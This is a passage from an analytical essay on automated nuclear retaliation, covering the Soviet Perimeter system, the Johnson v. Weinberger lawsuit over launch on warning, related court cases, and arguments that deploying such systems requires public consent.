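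With officers at the reserve post, that chance could be very small. With an automatic trigger, it would depend on what else could set off the sensors. Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could activate the system, and Korobushin replied that the system was not on. That answers the concern in peacetime but not in a crisis, the only time anyone would turn the system on. An accident with a Soviet warhead might cause the explosion, and a communications failure might cause the silence. A single American warhead could cause both in a war that the two governments were still trying to limit. Living leaders might choose not to retaliate for one explosion, but an automatic trigger would hold back only if its designers had planned for that case.

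There is no record of a leader holding back because of Perimeter, or even activating it in a crisis. The argument that the system encourages restraint is plausible in theory, and it is strongest for the version that leaves the final decision to people.

### A secret deterrent

Perimeter could restrain Soviet leaders even if nobody else knew about it, but it could deter an American strike on Moscow only if the Americans knew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009) made this point about deterrence in the headline of a commentary, *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost*, which is taken from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The commentary summarises a *Wired* article in which Nicholas Thompson reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, had not heard of the system. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator while Perimeter was being built, told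 Thompson, "I was never told about Perimeter."

Soviet officials constantly proclaimed that any nuclear attack would bring massive retaliation, and Danilevich said they did so to make retaliation look inevitable. But they did not tell the United States about the mechanism that was supposed to make retaliation hard to escape. Under the proposal to notify the adversary when activating the automatic mode, an American president would have known that killing the Soviet leaders could not prevent a reply. The Soviet leadership dropped the notification plan when it declined to adopt that mode.

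The Soviet public had no say in launch on warning or Perimeter. There was no open debate or vote on either, and the Supreme Soviet, the nominal legislature, had no independent power to refuse them. Kataev told Hines that the government lacked a proper structure for such decisions and that three or four men made them among themselves: the Party's general secretary, the defence minister, the Party secretary for the defence industry and the chairman of the commission that ran military production.

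Soviet political leaders did not always want to think about nuclear war. Danilevich remembered a 1972 exercise in which generals told Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" By Danilevich's account, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise before he left the General Staff in 1990, and they let the officers develop nuclear strategy on their own.

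Russia did not officially confirm that Perimeter existed until 2011, twenty years after the Soviet Union dissolved. That year General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper that the system was still on combat duty. He did not make clear how it works, and Russians still have no official account of whether an officer must approve its launch order.

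## Johnson v. Weinberger: can a computer declare war?

Soviet citizens had no way to challenge Perimeter, but people in the United States who objected to launch on warning could at least sue. On 29 February 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, asking a federal court to declare that the Constitution forbids a launch-on-warning system in peacetime. The courts dismissed the suit without deciding whether Johnson was right. At the appeal hearing, one judge restated his argument in a stronger form: whoever installs a system able to start a nuclear war by itself has already made the decision that the Constitution reserves for Congress.

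The deployment of cruise missiles in Johnson's hometown, London, moved him to act. He filed the complaint without a lawyer, with the advice and endorsement of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group concerned about military reliance on computers. In August 1985 he posted the complaint and a transcript of the appeal hearing on a Stanford electronic bulletin board, under the title "Can a computer declare war?" The complaint reached more engineers through *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an electronic newsletter (Neumann, 1985).

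### The complaint

Johnson sued over what he called "launch-on-warning capability" (LOWC). He defined it as any set of procedures under which the United States might fire "non-recoverable nuclear missiles" in retaliation after an electronic warning of an attack, but before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. His lawyer later explained that "hostilities" meant actual fighting, whether with guns or nuclear warheads.

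The wording matters. "Non-recoverable" leaves out bombers, which can take off on warning and turn back. Because the definition covers any procedure under which a launch "may occur", it takes in an option that a president might never use. And nothing in it requires a computer to give the order. A president who hears of the warning by telephone, deliberates for six minutes and orders a launch before the first explosion is using a launch-on-warning capability in Johnson's sense. The rest of his argument concerned something narrower, a system that leaves nobody time to judge. It ran as follows:

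1. The time for a response is too short for the president or his agents to exercise competent judgement.
2. The system is therefore essentially autonomous.
3. An autonomous system carries a substantial probability of accidental nuclear war through computer-related error.
4. That probability substantially surrenders both Congress's power to declare war and the president's ability to command the armed forces.

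Johnson had to show a personal stake as a plaintiff, so he added that the threat put his own life and property in danger. A separate count relied on the United Nations Charter, which obliges members to settle disputes without endangering international peace. On appeal, however, the lawyers' argument was about the Constitution.

Johnson's claim about the shortage of time is true of some attacks and doubtful for others. The Pentagon's secret estimates for a submarine attack supported it better than he could have known. But an attack by land-based missiles alone would leave the president perhaps six minutes, enough at least to ask whether the alarm made sense.

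The step from haste to autonomy is the weakest of the four, because a president who has too little time to judge well can still refuse to fire. Under American procedures, the missiles stay in their silos if he does nothing. Johnson might have answered that a president who always accepts the computer's warning adds nothing to the decision. There was no evidence of whether a president would always accept it, because as of mid-1980 officers had never convened the conference that would bring one in. Lower in the chain of command, the duty officers of 1979 and 1980 had within minutes doubted what their screens showed.

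To show a risk of accidental war, Johnson's lawyer wrongly cited the 3,703 routine conferences counted by Senators Hart and Goldwater as proof of "thousands of false alerts". The faulty chip of June 1980 was better evidence, but it proved only that computers can generate convincing false warnings. Showing a substantial probability of war would also require an estimate of how often such a warning would get past every human check, probably during a crisis. Johnson offered no estimate, and nobody had the data to make one.

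Other computer professionals were less alarmed. Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, pointed out in the same issue of Neumann's newsletter that nobody could fully test his system either. Failing to destroy a stray rocket might kill thousands of people, and a mistaken command might destroy a space shuttle, but he judged the risk acceptably low. He was defending the software for Reagan's missile shield, but he expected some system, perhaps one for launch on warning, to hold life-and-death authority over the whole planet "sooner or later". He therefore thought competent engineers should help make it reliable. Moore sympathised with those who thought any risk too great, and his comparison doesn't settle what error rate people should accept when a single mistake could kill millions.

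### Installing the system as a decision for war

The last step of Johnson's argument, as he wrote it, does not follow from the others, because creating a risk of accidental war does not transfer the power to declare war. Troops on a tense border also create such a risk, and Congress doesn't lose its power to declare war because they are there.

Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, heard the appeal in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. The transcript of the *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985) hearing attributes their questions to "the Court", so it does not identify which judge was speaking. One judge told John Penrose, the government's lawyer, that with this kind of capability the country could commit an act of war "without any decision being made by anyone", because a computer would decide whether to strike. The judge reasoned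 that putting the capability into service was "in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat" if certain events later occurred, and that the president would in effect have declared war without Congress. Penrose said he was not sure that this was Johnson's theory.

The judge's version treats a standing rule as a decision made in advance, and it does not depend on any estimate of risk. Someone who sets a machine to fire whenever two sensors agree has decided to go to war whenever they agree, even when both are wrong. If only Congress may decide to start a war, the president needs its approval before giving a machine that instruction.

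This argument is strong for a fully automatic system. It is much weaker if a person has to approve the launch, because installing the system then leaves the decision open. As far as the declassified record shows, the American option required such approval. A president's approval could become so hurried that it hardly counts, but the argument would then again be about how much time and evidence the president has, rather than who installed the system.

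### What Congress could and could not cure

Johnson's last step was to raise two constitutional objections. One was based on Article I, which gives Congress the power to declare war. The other was based on Article II, which makes the president Commander in Chief. Johnson argued that a president must exercise that command himself and may not delegate it to a computer.

A judge asked Claudia Brisson, who argued Johnson's appeal, whether Congress could cure his objections by approving the system. She replied that it could cure the Article I objection but not the one about the Commander in Chief. If only the Article I objection is sound, Johnson's suit was a demand for a vote in Congress, but if the Commander in Chief objection is sound, the system's supporters would need a constitutional amendment to make it lawful. A few legal scholars had gone further and suggested that no official may decide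 on nuclear war, because of the threat to life.

The Commander in Chief objection is harder to defend. Presidents had let generals order nuclear strikes in some emergencies, and navies have long laid mines that explode with nobody watching. Johnson had to explain why a launch computer was different from both. The best reason combines the computer's lack of judgement with the scale of what it might start. A general can notice that something is odd and hold fire, which a computer may be unable to do. A mine also lacks judgement, but it will not start a nuclear war by itself.

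Brisson made two concessions that weakened the objection. One was that it would not apply if a war were already under way. But the president is Commander in Chief in wartime too, and if he may not hand his discretion to a computer in peacetime, it is hard to see why he may do so during a war.

She also excluded missile defence from the suit. When a judge asked whether it would matter if the missiles were interceptors, she answered that the suit concerned only retaliatory missiles, the kind "aimed to destroy and kill". That left out even the Strategic Defense Initiative, although a missile shield would have to react at least as fast as a launch-on-warning system and so would leave at least as much to computers. The exclusion makes practical sense, because a mistaken interception would usually do far less harm. The computer scientist Jim Horning, reporting in Neumann's newsletter on a meeting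 of the Pentagon's panel on the shield's software, recorded the comment that a shield out of control could at worst hit "some innocent launch or satellite", unless its designers adopted a scheme that used nuclear weapons. But if retaliatory missiles are treated differently because of the danger of starting a war, the Commander in Chief objection depends on the Article I objection and adds little to it.

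### Bombers over American soil

The hardest question for Johnson's side came from a judge who imagined the United States at about the time of Pearl Harbor. In his example, many bombers from a country with which relations were very tense are flying over American territory but have not yet dropped anything. The judge asked whether the Constitution requires Congress to meet before the president sends up fighters to shoot them down, and Penrose said no. Asked whether the president may also destroy the foreign airfield they came from without asking Congress, Penrose said that the Constitution would not stop him.

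Most constitutional lawyers would agree with at least the first answer. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 changed Congress's power from "make war" to "declare war" partly so that the president could repel sudden attacks. If he may bomb an airfield before the enemy's bombs fall, he can presumably also fire missiles before the enemy's warheads land.

In fairness to Johnson, the judge acknowledged a difference between launching on warning and the imagined case of 1940. Missiles arrive within minutes, and the machines that interpret the evidence make mistakes, so "we may in fact respond to a nonattack". In that case the United States would have started the war. In the 1940 case, people had already identified the aircraft as bombers, and fighter pilots could take a closer look and turn back. A president who launches on warning can't be sure until after he has fired whether he is repelling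 an attack or starting a war.

The example shows that Congress need not approve a response to a real attack. It does not settle whether a president may, on his own authority, adopt a procedure that he knows will occasionally respond to a false alarm. The Constitution must allow for honest mistakes, since no warning is perfectly certain. Neither lawyer addressed how much evidence a president must require before an irreversible response.

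Penrose turned instead to deterrence. A missile from a submarine off Washington, he said, might land in three minutes this year and in ninety seconds next year. On Johnson's theory, the Constitution would prevent the president and Congress from building a capability that might make an enemy hesitate to launch such an attack. A judge agreed that the technology to respond would be a powerful deterrent. But Penrose's answer works only against the Commander in Chief objection, because the Article I objection disappears if Congress agrees to the system. His figures also supported Johnson's case. Johnson was right that nobody can exercise competent judgement in ninety seconds, and a reply that quick would have to come from a machine or from someone acting much like one.

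### The political-question reply

The government's main argument was that the dispute did not belong in court. The trial judge had agreed on 18 July 1984 and dismissed the case because it raised "political issues" that courts are not competent to decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985).

American judges call such a matter a political question, a term with a narrow legal meaning. In *Baker v. Carr*, a 1962 case about voting districts, the Supreme Court listed the signs of one. They include a constitutional text that assigns the matter to Congress or the president, a lack of workable standards for deciding it, and the need for a policy choice that judges should not make.

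Penrose told the Ninth Circuit that the issue was whether judges should be considering launch on warning at all, since the Constitution leaves military and diplomatic affairs to the other branches. It was not, he said, whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. A judge objected that the Constitution is quite clear about who declares war. Penrose said that presidents may commit forces to conflicts of limited time and scope. Asked whether launching nuclear missiles would be limited, he replied that it would be limited in time. The judge said, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

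Under further questioning, Penrose conceded that courts could rule if a president fought a long war while Congress refused to declare one. So his position was roughly that courts can sometimes rule on war powers but should wait for a conflict between the president and Congress, and that there was none here.

Both sides then had to explain what Congress's silence meant. Brisson argued that courts had refused to stop the Vietnam War because Congress had supported it through the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution and through funding. She added that some courts had been willing to hear challenges to the war, and cited *Mottola v. Nixon* as an example. Judge Trask, writing for the Ninth Circuit in that case, recorded that the government appealed because the trial judge had refused to dismiss the suit. Brisson could find no comparable approval by Congress for launch on warning. Penrose answered that Congress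 must have approved it, since it paid for the research and equipment. A judge replied that Congress does not approve something merely by appropriating money.

The judge's argument was the stronger one. A country can use the same satellites, radars and missiles whether or not it waits for explosions before launching, so paying for them reveals little about which posture Congress wanted. As Brisson said, the government had the equipment, and the orders about how to use it made it a launch-on-warning capability. Those orders were secret. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress at least knew there was a war to fund, whereas in 1981 their own research service was still describing launch on warning to them as a proposal. Some members may have received classified briefings. But according to the Dupuy Institute, Congress has never passed a law setting out when the United States may use nuclear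 weapons. The Atomic Energy Act makes the executive branch responsible for developing, producing and keeping the weapons, but does not set out when they may be used.

Penrose's stronger argument, which he had no time to develop, was that judges lacked a workable standard. A court might have to decide whether to require two kinds of sensor or three, or whether the president needed five minutes or ten. Johnson's definition avoids such questions by drawing the line at confirmed hostilities, a rule that a judge could apply fairly easily. To justify it, however, the judge would have to conclude that absorbing an attack is better than launching before it lands. Defence secretaries, generals and scientists had argued over that choice for twenty-five years, and neither constitutional clause resolves it. The political-question reply is much less convincing against the claim that Congress must approve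 a system that fires with no human decision, because a judge could rule on that claim without choosing a nuclear posture.

### A similar suit in New York

A federal court in New York considered a related challenge around the same time, in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (S.D.N.Y., 1984). The plaintiffs included people who lived near Greenham Common, the English air base where the United States was deploying cruise missiles. They argued that the deployment created a substantial risk of nuclear war or a nuclear accident. Members of Congress who joined them said that it violated their constitutional right to declare war.

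The plaintiffs in *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, who included members of Congress, also lost. In the 1985 appeal ruling, the judges held that they could not grant what the plaintiffs wanted without first making a policy choice that was not theirs to make. They called the claims of the members of Congress "not ripe for decision" and cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Lewis Powell argued that courts should stay out of such disputes until Congress as a whole confronts the president.

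These answers left very few possible plaintiffs. The courts would tell a citizen that the matter was for Congress, and would tell a few members of Congress that they must first persuade the rest. A majority in Congress could have sued, but it could have passed a law instead.

### No evidence of a policy

In November 1985 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Johnson's case for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times, the judges found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and said that federal courts cannot issue "advisory" opinions, meaning rulings on situations that have not arisen.

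By then the war plan had included a launch-under-attack option for six years. The evidence, including Odom's 1979 protest and Reagan's directive, was classified. Both documents later appeared in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019).

Whether the court was wrong depends on what it meant by a policy. Carter and Reagan had both directed that the United States would not rely on launching missiles on warning, so an official could have truthfully denied that this was the policy. But Johnson had challenged any procedures under which such a launch might occur, and by that definition the capability had existed for more than four years when he filed his complaint. The one remaining doubt is whether the 1979 option required a confirmed explosion, which would put it outside his definition.

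Some of the evidence was public. Officials had said that the capability existed, and the printed record of congressional hearings in 1976 quoted Henry Kissinger in words that seemed to imply the United States had adopted launch on warning. Others thought it was only a possibility. In 1981 Schaefer had placed it on a Pentagon "back burner". Johnson chose to rely on public knowledge alone and did not propose to call military witnesses about their orders. He sought only a declaration. Brisson suggested that if a court declared the capability unlawful, members of the armed forces might then come forward to support a request for an injunction. That plan avoided a dispute over secrets, but it meant the court would have to rule before hearing their evidence.

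The complaint was vague about whether the capability already existed, and the hearing before the Ninth Circuit made this worse. A judge remarked that Johnson did not seem to allege that it did. "Oh, we are," said Brisson, but when the judge asked again, she said only that it was "openly threatened and certainly possible". She then agreed that it was under development, and a moment later said that it did exist and that Johnson might need to amend the complaint to say so. This probably hurt Johnson's case. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a case at the outset, the judges must assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, as Brisson had reminded them. A plain statement that the war plan included the option would have been harder to reject as hypothetical.

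Still, Johnson could not have made that statement with any confidence, because Weinberger, the defendant, controlled the proof. Weinberger also kept Blair's report on launch on warning from Congress. There is no sign that Penrose knew what was in the war plan. He spoke of the capability as something the government might be acquiring, "if in fact" it was. But the executive branch kept an option secret and then won in court because nobody could show that it existed.

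Disclosure alone would probably not have changed the outcome. The trial judge's reason for dismissing the case did not depend on the contents of the war plan, and the appeal court could have adopted that reason, much as the judges in New York did.

### The second appeal and the cases that got through

Johnson went back to court. Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists a published decision in *Johnson v. Weinberger*, 851 F.2d 233, dated 27 June 1988. That is more than two years after the first appeal ended, which suggests a second suit. Johnson was again the one appealing, so he had presumably lost before the trial judge. This challenge did not end launch on warning either, and in 2020 Blair still listed it as one of three wartime contingencies programmed into the American nuclear posture.

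Two other groups of plaintiffs got further in 1988 by asking for much less. In March the Ninth Circuit ruled on a case about a network of radio towers that the Air Force was building to keep working during a nuclear war. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge* (1988), the court found no political question because the plaintiffs were challenging the Air Force's environmental assessments of the towers, not its decision to deploy them. The plaintiffs still lost, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war to put up the towers.

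The other case, *Romer v. Carlucci*, concerned the MX missile. Colorado and several environmental organisations complained that the Air Force had not properly assessed the effects of putting MX missiles in old Minuteman silos. A trial court called this a political question. The full appeal court reversed that finding and held that a 1983 act of Congress required an environmental statement covering all the missiles Congress had authorised for deployment (Heaney 1988, writing for the majority).

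Each case involved nuclear weapons, so the subject alone did not deter judges. They were willing to enforce a specific legal duty, and in the MX case Congress had written one. Johnson could rely only on two brief clauses of the Constitution, both written more than a century before the computer was invented. A statute requiring a vote in Congress before the government deployed any automatic launch system would have given a court a specific rule to apply, though secrecy could still have prevented anyone from proving a violation.

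Congress was slow to take up even the broader subject of the president's nuclear authority. DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution* reports that in November 2017 a congressional committee considered limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons on his own, the first time one had done so in more than forty years. Bills introduced earlier that year would have required a declaration of war before the president could authorise a first use. Johnson feared a different case, in which a president fires first while believing he is retaliating.

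## The argument that deployment needs public consent

Clifford Johnson's suit relied on the American Constitution, but the idea behind it could apply in any country with nuclear weapons. If a machine might start a war, the people whom that war would kill should have a say before their government switches the machine on. The argument has four steps:

1. When a government exposes people to a grave risk, they or their representatives should agree to it.
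2. A system that can fire nuclear weapons on a sensor report exposes people to a grave risk.
3. An automated system leaves nobody a decision to make in the crisis, so deployment is the last point at which agreement can count.
4. A government therefore needs public authorisation before it deploys such a system.

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 make it hard to deny that such systems are risky, although nobody can say how risky. The claims about consent and timing are easier to dispute. Five American writers supplied parts of the case for these claims. Herbert York and Sidney Lens wrote about computers and launch on warning. Richard Falk, Robert Dahl and Elaine Scarry wrote about nuclear weapons in general, and most of their arguments would hold even if a president had plenty of time to decide.

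### Consent to a grave risk

Governments often impose risks without a special vote, for instance when they license a dam or an airport. If every person living nearby could refuse, nobody would build either. The principle is therefore plausible only if it requires collective agreement rather than each person's consent, and only for risks so large that winning an ordinary election does not authorize a government to impose them. Accidental nuclear war is a good candidate because it could kill a large part of the population, people could not easily move out of its way, and no government could compensate them afterwards.

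Refusing the system is also risky. If Richard Garwin was right that quick launch would deter a Soviet attack on the silos, a government that rejected quick launch would also have endangered its people without asking them. The consent principle therefore supports letting the public choose between the two dangers, but it does not show that refusal should be the default. A better reason for that default is that a country that refuses the system can still deploy it a year later, while a launched missile cannot be recalled. This reason is weaker if an attack seems likely within that year.

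Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, has made the most ambitious claims about consent, comparing nuclear war with torture and with conventional war. The victim of torture consents to nothing, whereas conventional war "allows many levels of consent", since a legislature has to vote for it and large numbers of soldiers have to be willing to fight. "With nuclear weapons, there's zero consent," she says in a passage on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog (Gregory 2014, *Scarry thoughts*). In an earlier law-review article, Scarry disputed the common claim that consent has to "fall away" in an emergency because of the speed of war. She based her argument on social contract theory, the view that a government's authority rests on an agreement among the people it governs.

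Her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* appeared in 2014. According to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she holds that the social contract exists to prevent injury and that nuclear arsenals are contrary to this purpose. The "monarchy" in the title is a country where one leader can decide alone to use a nuclear weapon. The publisher's summary (W. W. Norton, *Thermonuclear Monarchy*) contrasts this with the Constitution, under which both Congress and the citizens are supposed to test a decision for war.

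Scarry objects to the weapons themselves, regardless of who or what fires them, but her point about soldiers is also relevant to automation. A conventional war can fail because too few people are willing to fight it, whereas a nuclear launch needs only a president and some crews, and an automatic launch would need neither.

Scarry's conclusion also conflicts with the argument for a vote on deployment. She told *Harvard Magazine*, "We have to choose between nuclear weapons and democracy." Ablow's *Interview with Elaine Scarry* summarises her book as arguing that the way governments deploy nuclear arms makes it impossible for the populace to consent to their use. If that is right, a referendum on a launch computer would be worthless, because voters would be agreeing to a machine and not to any particular war.

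Scarry's claim that nuclear weapons allow no consent at all seems too strict. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how it will turn out, as long as the surgeon explains the dangers. People can likewise agree in advance to a rule for using force, and they do so whenever a legislature ratifies a defence treaty. But the comparison also implies that a government would have to explain a great deal. Scarry has since lectured on how hard it is to imagine the injuries of a nuclear war, and voters who cannot imagine them are not giving informed consent. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, called her case "legally interesting but highly abstract". The criticism is fair in at least one respect, because a theory that rules out consent to any nuclear weapons gives little help to a legislature choosing between two ways of controlling them.

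Falk, an international lawyer at Princeton, reached a similar view in *Indefensible Weapons* (1982), which he wrote with the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. He argued that nuclear weapons damage democracy even if nobody ever fires one, because a government that must always be ready to use them concentrates power and keeps secrets in peacetime. His argument does not depend on computers, and automation would at most make the damage worse.

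### Why agreement would have to come early

York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, attacked launch on warning in Scientific American's *Military Technology and National Security* (1969). According to Schaefer's summary of the article, York thought the scheme technically feasible but "morally and politically unacceptable", because only a "preprogrammed President" would take part in the decision.

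He explained the phrase the following April in York (1970), *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*. He predicted that the Pentagon's planned missile defence would disappoint its supporters, and that officials would then turn to launch on warning as the surest, quickest and cheapest way to save the Minuteman force. A launch decision would have to come within a few minutes, or perhaps twenty at most, so York thought it would fall to a computer, a "pre-programmed President" or a pre-programmed delegate. Each would carry out a plan that "apolitical analysts" had written long before. He told the senators that, in effect, neither the president nor Congress would "really be a party" to the decision to end civilisation.

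York therefore thought the real decision was made during planning, years before any alarm. This is the most useful part of his testimony for the consent argument, because legislators have time to take part in planning. He was too pessimistic about the crisis itself when he said there would be no time to check whether the signals were a false alarm. In 1979 and 1980, officers checked within minutes. In those cases, however, other sensors contradicted the officers' screens, and York's description fits a fast submarine attack much better.

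York also noticed that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, shared his worry. In 1969 Gromyko had said that the systems controlling weapons were "becoming increasingly autonomous" from the people who made them, and that human decisions depended "in the last analysis" on what computers concluded. York proposed an arms-control agreement rather than a public vote. The agreement would stop missile defences and multiple warheads, so that neither country would feel forced to adopt a hair trigger.

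Lens, a left-wing critic of American military policy, came closer to demanding public consent. Schaefer reports that in a January 1981 article he objected to giving "generals, surveying radar and computers" the power to launch an attack. He argued that presidents had already taken over much of Congress's power to declare war, and that launch on warning would leave the public with even less say. Lens included the generals, so his complaint was about unelected control as well as machines.

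York and Lens's support for the claim about timing depends on the system, because the claim holds fully only for a machine that fires without human approval. The appeal judge's argument in Johnson's case has the same limit. If a president must approve the launch, the consent argument can rest only on the weaker claim that nobody else can take part once the alarm has sounded. Michael Krepon, who co-founded the Stimson Center, a research institute, accepts this weaker claim in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016). He writes that any use of nuclear weapons is "essentially an authoritarian decision" and that in the worst cases the "timelines are too short to allow for democratic process".

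In 1984 Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a president should need the approval of a special committee of Congress before using nuclear weapons first, but even this proposal exempted launch on warning. The Federation's *Consultation on First Use* (1984) shows a chart from the press conference that lists it as one of three exempted kinds of attack. A committee could meet during the days of fighting that would probably precede a first use in Europe, but not while missiles were in the air, so legislators can influence launch on warning only beforehand.

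The weaker claim applies to every weapon that one person can fire quickly, including a submarine missile under the most careful human control. Someone who accepts it has a reason to want public consent to the whole nuclear posture, of which automation is only the clearest case.

Public consent can count at any time before the alarm, so deployment is not quite the last point at which to ask for it. A government can switch a system off on any quiet day after deploying it, and Soviet leaders would have had to activate Perimeter during a crisis before it could order a launch. This is a reason to ask for consent more than once, since the missiles, the sensors and the enemy all change, and a vote taken in 1980 is weak evidence of what people would accept in 1995.

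York's testimony on missile defence shows that when governments tell the public there will be no time to consult anyone, the shortage of time results from their own earlier decisions about weapons. In June 1969 he told a House subcommittee that an interceptor needs a hair trigger, to fire at "precisely the correct second", and a trigger stiff enough never to fire on a false alarm or without orders from the top. He called these requirements contradictory in York (1969), *York Testifies on ABM*, but added that missiles meant for retaliation can avoid the contradiction, because nothing forces a country to retaliate at a moment its attacker has picked. A country that keeps enough weapons safe from attack can give its leaders hours to decide.

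### Guardians and citizens

The oldest objection is that the public does not know enough. Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, partly agreed in 1953. In an essay that Arms Control Wonk excerpts, he wrote that atomic energy involved choices that seemed to "defy wide popular understanding and control", and that traditional theories of democracy gave "no rational answer". Because of secrecy, very few people were making decisions that affected enormous numbers of others. He acknowledged that this might be temporary.

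In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl contrasted democracy with what he called guardianship, after the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. Supporters of guardianship hold that most people are not competent to govern and that a minority with superior knowledge and virtue should govern for them. Dahl thought that democracies had come close to accepting this arrangement for nuclear weapons without ever deciding to. A democracy may delegate a task to experts if citizens can still judge the results and take the power back, but citizens who no longer understand or control a policy have given it up rather than delegated it.

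He replied to the guardians that governing well takes moral judgement as well as technical skill. A missile engineer may know better than anyone how often a sensor fails, but this does not help him decide how many foreign lives it is right to risk to protect American ones. Strategic choices also combine guesses about engineering, foreign leaders and human behaviour under stress, and no one is an expert in all three.

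York and Garwin were physicists who had advised presidents on weapons. Both thought launch on warning was technically possible, and both accepted that no safeguard could rule out a mistake. Garwin judged the risk worth taking, while York judged it unacceptable. More physics would not have settled their disagreement. In 1980, the Christian Science Monitor's *Scrap the MX plan* made a similar point about a president's decision to launch, which it said "cannot be resolved by scientific analysis" because the decision expresses a person's deepest values.

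An essay in The New York Review of Books goes further and argues that nuclear strategy is simple enough for amateurs. It notes that people without military or nuclear training came up with the idea of deterrence within weeks of Hiroshima. The argument is convincing for broad questions, such as whether to wait for an explosion before firing, but less so for the reliability of a warning system. Citizens cannot work out how often satellites and radars might be wrong at the same time, and the contractors who once called that chance "infinitesimal" were badly overconfident. Voters would have to rely on experts for such estimates, so it matters whether they would hear from several who disagree or from one who is selling a system.

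### Secrets and doubts

A government can also object that it cannot explain a launch system to voters without explaining it to the enemy. *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons*, a *Dissent* essay sympathetic to public debate, grants that secret information could "in principle" change how attractive a particular weapon looks. Some details have to stay secret, because an enemy that knew a system ignored attacks of fewer than a hundred missiles could fire ninety-nine.

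But people can decide whether they want the machine without knowing the threshold. They need to know whether it can fire without a person's approval, roughly what kinds of evidence it requires, who can turn it off, and how often its sensors have been wrong. The United States released much of the information about sensor errors in 1980, in the report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, without obvious harm. Blair suspected a less respectable motive for secrecy, writing that the dangers of launch on warning were "so obvious and unnerving" that the Pentagon went to great lengths to hide its plans from the American public. He was a partisan in the dispute, but the declassified memoranda support him, since they show officials worrying about Congress and public opinion.

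Deterrence raises a separate difficulty. American officials deliberately kept Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning, and a public vote would end that uncertainty. The Pentagon's general counsel, Chapman Cox, made a version of this argument against Stone's committee. He wrote that an enemy must believe NATO is ready to use any weapon it has, so an extra procedure before first use would weaken deterrence. The Federation of American Scientists answered that the government already accepted such procedures. President Kennedy had put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, which made them slower to use, and NATO's rules required consultation among allies.

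That answer works for a war that builds up over days. For a sudden attack, the value of keeping an enemy in doubt depends on what the public decides. A vote to forbid fully automatic launch would weaken deterrence little, because an enemy still couldn't be sure whether the president would fire on warning. If the public voted to forbid any launch before a confirmed explosion, an enemy would know that the missiles would still be in their silos when its warheads arrived. Americans might accept that loss of deterrence because their submarines could still retaliate. As critics of Perimeter's secrecy pointed out, deterrence is a reason to disclose an automatic system.

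### Presidents, elections and machines

A president's election is weak evidence that the public consents to automated launch. A vote for a candidate covers every issue at once, and voters cannot reward or punish a policy they have never heard of. Carter and Reagan, for example, both set rules on launch on warning in secret directives. After a mistaken launch, there might also be no next election in which to hold anyone responsible. One could still argue that choosing a president is all the consent a democracy needs, since an election gives the winner authority to make many hard decisions that nobody discussed in the campaign.

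Electing a president who shares the public's doubts has also not been enough to change the nuclear launch posture. Two presidents since the Cold War disliked keeping weapons ready for rapid launch, but both left the posture in place. According to the National Security Archive (2001), George W. Bush said in a major campaign speech in May 2000 that the United States should take "as many weapons as possible" off "high-alert, hair-trigger status". A year later, as president, he gave a speech on nuclear policy that did not mention the subject. Blair reports that Barack Obama thought it crazy to make a president decide so fast, yet the guidance issued under Obama in 2013 told the Pentagon only to rely less on launch on warning and to keep the option available.

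However, legislators have not always been more cautious than presidents. In the mid-2010s Congress began using its annual defence acts to forbid spending on taking the land-based missiles off alert. Anyone who wants elected representatives to decide has to accept that they may choose the less cautious policy.

Other critics ask why people should fear a machine more than a single leader with sole authority. Blair gives two examples. During the Middle East war of October 1973, a group of officials put American nuclear forces on high alert while President Nixon, who had been drinking, was asleep. Blair was on duty in his launch centre that night and learned only later who had been in charge. In an exercise some years later, President Carter reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive counterattack that all but guaranteed the destruction of American cities. Blair heard this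 from a retired general who said he had stood beside Carter.

Although a launch computer would not drink or lose its temper, installing one would not normally take any power away from the president. The leader could still start a war without any alarm, and the computer could also start one because of a false alarm. Automation would replace the danger of a reckless leader only if the government also removed that leader's power to order a launch, which the supporters of quick launch have not proposed. The president's sole authority is a good reason to demand public consent for the president's launch powers as well as for automated ones.

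People around a leader can also sometimes intervene. According to Blair, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the Pentagon to contact him or Henry Kissinger before carrying out any unexpected nuclear order from Nixon. Schlesinger had no clear legal right to do this, and such interventions are not a reliable safeguard. A computer has no equivalent check unless its designers have provided one.

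### People without a vote

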